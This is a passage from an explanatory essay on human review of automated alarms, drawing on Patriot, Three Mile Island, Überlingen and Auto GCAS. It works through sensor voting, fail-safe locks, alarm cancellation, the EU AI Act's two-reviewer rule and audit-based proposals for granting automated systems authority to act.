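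The second shootdown, on 2 April, killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. Paul Scharre describes it in his book *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby, which stopped them from firing. When a track appeared that looked like an incoming missile, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. By Scharre's account, the system was set to fire automatically, so it fired once the launchers were ready, without anyone ordering it to. The officer apparently believed that a human would still have to approve the shot, as in approval mode.

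The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. It also argued that even a very rare error was likely to happen at least once, because coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties with about 60 Patriot units in the area, creating millions of occasions on which a unit could have misjudged a friendly aircraft. Patriot also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, apparently with success. Counting those and the two friendly aircraft, nine of its 11 engagements were correct. That precision of 82 percent would be excellent for a school's gun detector, but Patriot's response to a false alarm was to fire a missile meant to destroy an aircraft with people in it.

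### Three Mile Island

People can also override an automatic response that is correct. Early on 28 March 1979, a pump failure at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania raised the pressure in the reactor. A relief valve opened to lower it and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed.

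About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the reactor, which was the right response to a leak. But the operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, and concluded that there was too much water in the system. They had been trained not to let that tank fill up. Within a few minutes they had switched off one pump and cut back the flow from the others. In fact the reactor was losing water, and the level in the tank was rising because steam forming in the reactor was pushing water into it.

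Someone closed off the leak at Three Mile Island after nearly two and a half hours. By then the fuel was badly damaged, and about half of the core eventually melted. The presidential commission under John Kemeny concluded that the accident would have remained relatively insignificant if the operators or their supervisors had left the emergency cooling on.

The commission did not attribute the operators' mistake to carelessness. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in 1977, while their reactor was running at low power, and had found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had warned colleagues that operators might shut off the cooling too early, but the warning never reached Three Mile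 Island.

The operators had far longer to act than the Patriot crew, and they could have restored the full flow at any moment. They didn't because every instrument they relied on seemed to fit their explanation. More time for review helps only if the reviewer uses it to find information that could change the decision.

### Two instructions above Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on course to collide at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system. The units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend.

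The German accident investigators reconstructed the last 43 seconds:

1. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend.
2. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed.
3. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the system was telling them to climb. The crew continued to descend, and the controller, who didn't know about the TCAS instructions, repeated his own.
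4. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

The collision happened at about 34,900 feet. If the Tupolev had stayed level and the Boeing had descended as it did, they would have passed about 1,100 feet apart. The automatic instructions depended on both crews following them, or at least on neither doing the opposite, so one crew's override was worse than no response.

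The Tupolev's crew had some reason to obey the controller. The investigators found the rules on what to do when TCAS and a controller disagree incomplete and partly contradictory, and the crew's own documents gave the controller a leading role. The controller was also giving them an urgent order, and they couldn't know that he had less information than TCAS. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in January 2001 after a similar conflict of instructions, but the international rules had not changed. Those rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise.

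Controllers in Karlsruhe received a separate automatic warning of the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried repeatedly to phone Zurich, but maintenance work had put the lines out of order. The same work had switched off the visual version of that warning on the screen of the Zurich controller, who was covering two workstations alone.

### Why the cases can't give a rate

Case reports can't show how often people mishandle alarms, because some outcomes are much more likely than others to become public.

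| Alert | What the person did | How the case becomes known |
|---|---|---|
| False | Rejected it | Usually never, unless the alarm was spectacular |
| False | Confirmed it | The people wrongly stopped complain, or an inquiry follows |
| True | Rejected it | Harm follows, and somebody later finds the alert |
| True | Confirmed it | Police or the company announce a success |

Thousands of cancelled alerts in Baltimore County attracted no attention, but one made national news after its cancellation got lost. News reports alone would therefore suggest that human review hardly ever works. Company announcements mislead in the other direction. ZeroEyes told the *Washington Post* that it had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, but that figure leaves out its false alerts.

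Inquiries sometimes report the total number of alarms. After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported on 18 months of missile warnings. In that time, officers dealt with about 3,700 routine alarms and formally assessed nearly 150 others as possible attacks. Only four led to a higher state of alert for bomber or missile crews. The famous alarms were therefore a tiny fraction of the total, and outsiders never heard of nearly all the alarms that people handled.

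Even if the total number of cancelled alerts were known, one failure would be too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. If Baltimore County had cancelled 3,000 alerts and lost track of one cancellation, the best estimate would be one failure in 3,000, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about one in 540 to one in 120,000. The true rate could be even higher, because the district might not have heard about other lost cancellations if the principal had called the police and the students had already gone home.

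## Designs that keep a person in the decision

In the invented lobby, an owner who wants the guard to decide must also choose what the turnstile does while the guard is checking, and what it does if the guard never answers. Those choices determine how much harm a slow, absent or mistaken guard can do.

### Approval, veto and unanswered alerts

If nobody answers an alert, a system in approval mode does nothing, while one in veto mode carries out the response. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) proposes a way to control software agents inside companies. Its system either drops a request for approval when the time runs out or holds it until someone answers. Its examples of actions that need approval include permanently blocking a bank account and restarting a safety-critical industrial process.

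Nobody has reviewed an unanswered alert, so the break-even point for a system with no reviewer, F / (F + M), also determines which default is better. Veto mode is better when the chance that an alert is true is above that point. At the gate, 1.8 percent of alerts are true, so an unanswered alert should lock the turnstile, which has a break-even point of 1 percent, but not the whole building, which has one of 9.2 percent.

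Both modes let a person catch false alarms but add some delay. In veto mode, a button that confirms the match immediately can cut the countdown short. Approval mode fails when nobody is at the desk, and veto mode fails when the countdown is shorter than a proper check. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual article on security software, Ghanem (2026) makes this a rule: if the decision window is shorter than a competent review, approval isn't an option, and the owner has to choose between letting the system act within limits and not automating the response.

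### A mild first step

A system can take a small, reversible step at once and leave the serious one to a person. At the gate, the system could show a "please wait" sign while the guard compares the faces. Suppose the wait does 0.1 units of harm to a harmless visitor. As before, there are about 56 false alarms for every true alert, a 60-second delay is as bad as a miss, and the guard acts on a tenth of the false alarms and dismisses 2 percent of the true alerts. The guard takes 20 seconds to compare the faces.

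| Arrangement | Loss per true alert |
|---|---|
| Turnstile locks at once | 56 |
| Guard checks while the visitor walks on | 40 |
| Guard checks while the visitor waits | 13 |
| Guard checks, but half of the real threats ignore the sign | 29 |

The mild step helps because it keeps a threat from doing damage during the 20 seconds the guard takes to respond. It helps less against the people the gate is meant to stop, because they have a reason not to wait.

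Huynh, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*, built a system for school and college networks that uses fixed rules to sort alerts by risk. It can block a high-risk address immediately if its safety checks allow it, asks an administrator about a medium-risk one, and puts a low-risk one on a watch list. Blocks have a time limit. Because many users can share one address, the system checks a list of protected addresses twice, the second time just before it acts. In laboratory tests, the rules chose the intended response in all 30 borderline cases. The alerts were simulated, so the tests show that the software follows its rules but not that the rules suit a real network.

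*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) adapts the rules for self-driving cars to automated cyber defence and requires the owner to rehearse undoing each response, to check that it can actually be reversed. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the system loses its authority to act until it passes a new test. In one of the paper's two scenarios, software mistakes an approved data migration for ransomware and isolates a server. The rollback works, but the error could have been avoided if someone had told the software about the migration. The evaluation consists of these two scenarios and includes no field data.

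A time-limited block also ends by default if nobody intervenes. A wrongly blocked user then regains access without having to complain, but an attacker whose alert nobody has read also regains access.

### Limits on how much can shut down at once

Another design caps the total effect of automatic responses. In Canale's simulated company of 200 employees, the software isolated 16 accounts or machines a day. At that rate, it would rarely reach a cap of five an hour. But if a bad update made the software suspect every laptop, the cap would keep 195 employees working for the first hour while an analyst found out why.

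The cap reduces the harm from false alarms that share a cause, with no drawback on ordinary days. Its main drawback comes in a large attack. If ransomware reached 40 laptops within a minute, the software would isolate five and leave 35 waiting for an analyst, who took a median of nearly half an hour in the simulation. An attacker who knew about the cap could also use it up with decoys.

Some proposals base the limit on how much a single action can affect instead of on a count. In *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), an agent may restart one simple service after a policy check, but several people have to sign before it changes a group of network access rules. In an example from Kang and colleagues, software may isolate a single computer but may never cancel a whole organisation's credentials. Neither kind of limit covers other people's systems. In the flash crash of 2010, each trading firm's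 pause was small, but the market lost its buyers because so many firms paused together.

### Acting at the last useful moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in fighter aircraft leaves the decision to the pilot until the pilot can no longer make it. It continually predicts the path a recovery manoeuvre would take and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When the manoeuvre would only just clear the ground, the computer takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes such systems as supervisors that leave the pilot alone in safe situations. The pilots who most need these systems may be disoriented, or unconscious from the force of a turn.

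An automatic system that acts late causes fewer false alarms, because nearly every pilot who intends to pull up has already done so. Suppose an aircraft dives at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second over flat ground. An immediate pull-up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity, loses about 210 metres of height. A warning that gave the pilot two seconds to react would have to sound 250 metres higher, at about 460 metres, where a pilot practising an attack may be fully in control. Engineers call an unnecessary or premature activation a "nuisance", and *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) warns that nuisances disrupt the pilot's work and damage trust in the system.

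*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) quotes requirements that allow some misses so that the system avoids doing harm. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre or switch the system off. Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that runs most of its fighters, lists the same aim: the system should activate only when a collision would otherwise follow. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that, in an early rescue, the system pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact.

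Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 F-16s, apparently from an older count. It also says that 75 percent of F-16 deaths come from flying a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98 percent of those. Both organisations helped to develop the system, and neither page gives the number of needless activations. Other forces evidently find the record convincing. The US Navy is about to install the system on two types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, and Israel will put it on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

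Delaying the automatic response until the last useful moment also works in the lobby. A visitor takes about ten seconds to reach the turnstile, so locking it nine seconds after the alert works as well as locking it immediately, and the guard can use those nine seconds to decide. This design depends on knowing when the last useful moment is. It can be worked out from physics for an aircraft and from the floor plan for a lobby, but nobody knows it for an intruder in a computer network.

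A machine can also complete a decision that a person has already made. In 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, pulled up immediately after a terrain warning but forgot that they had extended the speed brakes. Inagaki argues that it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes at once, and that the aircraft would have cleared the mountain if the brakes had retracted automatically when the pilots applied full thrust.

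### Sensor voting

Voting rules combine the outputs of several sensors to determine whether to raise an alert. Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm in 1 percent of harmless cases and misses 5 percent of threats, and the sensors' errors are independent.

| Rule | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 5% |
| Either of two | 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% | 0.05² = 0.25% |
| Both of two | 0.01² = 0.01% | 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% |
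| Two of three | 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.03% | 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.73% |

With two sensors, the owner can reduce false alarms only by missing more real events, or the reverse. Adding a third sensor and acting when any two agree reduces both errors. The system must wait for a second sensor to agree, which can take a fraction of a second on a machine or several seconds if the sensors are far apart.

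Two sensors also make it possible to divide the work between the system and a person. If the system acts when both sensors raise an alert and calls a guard when only one does, it acts on its own in 0.01 percent of harmless cases and 90 percent of threats. The guard checks another 2 percent of harmless cases and 9.5 percent of threats. Both sensors miss 0.25 percent of threats.

Requiring sensors to agree helps much less when they share a fault. Suppose that half of each sensor's false alarms come from something that affects all three, such as a power surge. The two-of-three rule then gives false alarms in about 0.51 percent of harmless cases, 17 times the figure in the table. Even if only a tenth of the false alarms have a shared cause, the rate is 0.12 percent, four times the figure in the table. Adding a fourth or fifth sensor with the same weakness wouldn't prevent these false alarms,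 because the surge would set it off too. ShakeAlert issued a false warning in December 2025 because three of the five stations that seemed to agree had the same communications fault.

Sensors can fail together without any common part. Suppose that half of all threats are easy and no sensor misses them, while each sensor misses 10 percent of the hard ones. The average miss rate is still 5 percent, but two sensors both miss 0.5 percent of threats (half of 10 percent squared) instead of 0.25 percent. Ghanem gives the general formula, which he takes from work by Eckhardt and Lee on software:

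chance that both fail = product of the two failure rates + covariance

The covariance between two sensors' errors is positive when the same cases are hard for both. In one reported experiment, coding agents wrote 48 versions of one program. Majority votes among three versions reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, a much smaller reduction than independent errors would have allowed. A human reviewer counts as a sensor in this formula, and a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict first is no longer independent of it.

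### The first minutes of a reactor accident

Nuclear power stations use voting among sensors to start their emergency systems, often requiring two out of four to agree. With the error rates above, that rule gives about 0.06 percent false alarms and 0.05 percent misses. Staff can also remove one sensor for repair and still have a two-out-of-three vote.

Reactor designers plan the first minutes of an accident as if there were no operators. In Germany and several other countries, the automatic systems have to keep the reactor safe for 30 minutes without any human action. European power companies' joint requirements for new reactors allow the same 30 minutes before anyone in the control room has to act, and an hour before anyone has to act elsewhere in the plant. Operators can use this time to silence the alarms, find out what has happened and look up the procedure. Human review adds no delay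 in this design because the automatic systems have already started the urgent response, and people decide only what to do next.

The rule reduces misses, but the owner has to buy extra equipment and accept false shutdowns. Shutting down a 1,000-megawatt reactor needlessly for one day loses about $1.2 million of electricity, assuming a price of $50 per megawatt-hour. The rule also covers only accidents that the designers foresaw. Operators can still do harm, even though nobody relies on them to act. At Three Mile Island, they throttled the emergency cooling within minutes. Britain's nuclear regulator therefore also expects designs in which staff can start a protective action but can't cancel a correct one.

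### A door has no single safe state

A reactor is safe in nearly every emergency once it is shut down and cooled, so engineers can design it to shut down when a sensor fails or the power is lost. A door has no comparable safe state, because locking it to keep out an attacker can trap people in a fire, while leaving it unlocked so they can escape also lets the attacker in.

Lock makers offer two defaults for a power failure. A fail-safe lock opens, and a fail-secure lock stays shut. "Safe" refers to the safety of people inside during a fire. An attacker who cuts the power opens every fail-safe lock in the building, while fail-secure locks can keep firefighters out.

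The usual solution is a lock that stops people from entering, with a handle or push bar on the inside that always opens the door mechanically, regardless of the software. This reduces the harm of a false lockdown and adds almost no delay. It fails if someone inside opens the door to the attacker, and it can't hold a suspect who is already in the building. As a compromise, some American codes allow an exit that unlocks 15 seconds after someone pushes the bar, or immediately when the fire alarm sounds. An attacker can exploit the immediate release by setting off the alarm. At a school near Jonesboro, Arkansas, in 1998, two boys set off the fire alarm and shot at the pupils and teachers who came out.

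Cockpit door locks show how a veto can fail. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines fitted doors that hijackers couldn't break down. On many aircraft, cabin crew can enter an emergency code if the pilots lose consciousness. The door then opens after a countdown unless someone in the cockpit refuses. The designers assumed that anyone able to refuse would have a good reason. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot kept his captain locked out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

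### Cancelling an alarm

A reviewer's correct decision doesn't help people who don't hear about it, as when the principal at Kenwood High School missed the cancellation. If 15 people receive an alert, as they did there, and each has a 95 percent chance of noticing the cancellation, the chance that all 15 notice it is only 46 percent (0.95¹⁵). If the system asks for an acknowledgement and sends the message again to anyone who hasn't given one, each person's chance rises to 99.75 percent and the chance for all 15 rises to 96 percent. If the original alert went to only three people, the chance that all of them notice the cancellation would be 86 percent even without a second message.

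The sender of an alarm needs a list of everyone who received it, and a cancellation should replace the alarm on the screen instead of arriving as another message. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones a false warning of a missile attack. Staff cancelled it within minutes, but that only stopped further transmissions. Phones that already had the warning received no correction until 38 minutes after the alarm.

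Cancellation shortens the harm from false alarms without delaying the response. People who heard about the alarm by telephone won't learn of the cancellation unless whoever told them also passes on the correction. A wrong cancellation turns a true alert into a miss for everyone at once, so the authority to cancel should be protected as carefully as the authority to raise the alarm.

### Two people for one face

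Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires human review for remote biometric identification, which includes some face recognition. These systems identify people by comparing their biometric data with a database, typically at a distance and without their taking part. Whoever uses such a system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

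The requirement has two main exceptions. It doesn't cover systems that only check whether someone is the person they claim to be, such as a gate that compares a traveller with a passport. It also doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers two checks disproportionate. Supermarkets and offices can't use the second exception, although a false match usually does more harm when the police act on it.

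The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed it to 2 December 2027.

Requiring two reviewers to agree applies the both-of-two rule, which reduces false alarms but adds misses. Howard's volunteers who saw the label "same person" confirmed 25 percent of false matches and rejected 28 percent of true ones. Two reviewers with those error rates, working independently, would together confirm only 6 percent of false matches but miss 48 percent of true ones. If they review at the same time, the decision takes as long as the slower reviewer. If the second reviewer copies the first, the owner pays for a second person without changing the error rates.

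### Do such checks become a formality?

Critics object that reviewers end up approving whatever the system proposes, so the check only moves the blame onto a person. The experiments on automation bias and on passport officers support the critics. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) predicts that reviewers with a long queue will approve familiar actions quickly. Ghanem hypothesizes that when there are many actions, checking a sample thoroughly would catch more errors than having a person approve every one, but he says nobody has tested this directly.

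In practice, reviewers do sometimes overrule automated alerts. Reviewers in Baltimore County cancelled the great majority of thousands of gun alerts, and staff in New Zealand supermarkets discarded most doubtful face matches before approaching anyone. Many alerts in both places were wrong, which gave reviewers a reason to check them that they rarely have with a very accurate system.

Ghanem reports that Buçinca and colleagues found people relied less on a machine when they had to form their own judgement before seeing its answer. A watchlist alert reveals the software's answer as soon as it appears. An owner could mix in pairs of faces that the software had rejected, so that the reviewer wouldn't know which pairs were alerts. Adding one rejected pair for every alert would double the reviewer's work.

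Owners can test whether a reviewer's check has become a formality. If 2 percent of a system's alerts are false, a reviewer who catches even half of the false ones has less than a 1 percent chance of confirming 500 alerts in a row, so a run that long suggests that the reviewer is missing most of them. The test needs a known error rate and plenty of errors. A system as precise as the London police cameras makes too few, so its owner would have to insert false matches.

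There is little evidence on how well people supervise newer systems. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of language models that help run computer networks, lists fatigue, automation bias, time pressure and unclear responsibility as reasons human approval can fail. It found no study devoted to how people perform when they work alongside such a model over a long period. The objection to relying on human approval is therefore strong when nobody measures how well reviewers perform, but it weakens if the system's owner tests them and acts on the results.

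### When a system may act by itself

Several proposals from 2026 reverse the usual order by having a person review everything at first and letting the system earn the authority to act, one kind of action at a time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* proposes a separate record for each kind of action, so that a good record on one gives no authority for another. Each record must include requests that reviewers rejected or never answered. If reviewers approve 60 of 100 requests, reject 10 and leave 30 unanswered, the approval rate is 60 percent, but leaving out the unanswered requests raises it to 86 percent.

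Ghanem would decide by five properties of the action:

- how much harm a mistake does
- how easily someone can undo it
- whether the decision window is shorter than a human review
- whether an independent check exists
- whether an attacker can influence the inputs

Under the rules in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), software may block a network address by itself if the block expires automatically, and may isolate an important server by itself only if the owner has tested automatic restoration. Only people may change these limits, and each widening is recorded under the name of the person who allowed it. Evidence for widening the limits can come from simulations and from "shadow mode", in which a system reports what it would have done without doing it. The system may not judge its own evidence or approve its own promotion.

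The most precise proposal is Deng's *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026). Banks automatically approve payments with a low fraud score, block those with a high one and send the rest to analysts. In Deng's method, people audit a random sample of the automatic decisions. The system may keep approving or blocking payments in a given range of scores only if recent audits show that its error rate there is below a fixed limit. Otherwise, those payments go back to analysts.

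On one day in Deng's tests, the limit for automatic approval was 2 percent fraud. Analysts had audited 6,643 earlier payments in the low range and found 85 frauds, or 1.3 percent. Allowing for chance, the true rate could have been as high as 1.9 percent, so the system was allowed to approve payments automatically. It approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments and left 490 to analysts, who also audited 308 of the approved ones. Analysts handled 24 percent of the payments instead of all of them. Of the approved payments, 1.5 percent were fraudulent.

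Audits take up the analyst time that automation is supposed to save. In the data set that includes this day, auditing 10 percent of decisions left analysts with 23 percent of the payments. Auditing 5 percent left them with 27 percent, because the evidence supported less automation, and auditing 30 percent left them with 38 percent. Evidence also counts for less as it ages. When Deng assumed that the fraud rate could drift each day by 2.5 percent of the permitted limit, automation in that data set fell from 84 to 5 percent of payments. The owner has to choose how much drift to assume, because past audits can't show what has changed since.

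All the audits were simulated on old data, and the method failed one test. On a fourth data set, of synthetic account applications, it should have returned every case to analysts under the largest assumed drift, but it still automated 99 percent. Automatic approval qualified in all three main data sets but automatic blocking in only one, because blocking needs good evidence about the rare cases and there are few of those to audit.

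For rarer threats, the evidence may never be enough. To show with 95 percent confidence that an error rate is below a limit, an owner who finds no errors at all needs at least

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − limit)

audited cases. That is 149 cases for a limit of 2 percent and nearly 30,000 for a limit of 0.01 percent. A school that wanted its cameras to lock doors without review, and would accept one false lockdown in 20, would need 59 alerts in a row that all showed a real gun. With one real gun a year, that would take 59 years, and the software would have changed many times by then.
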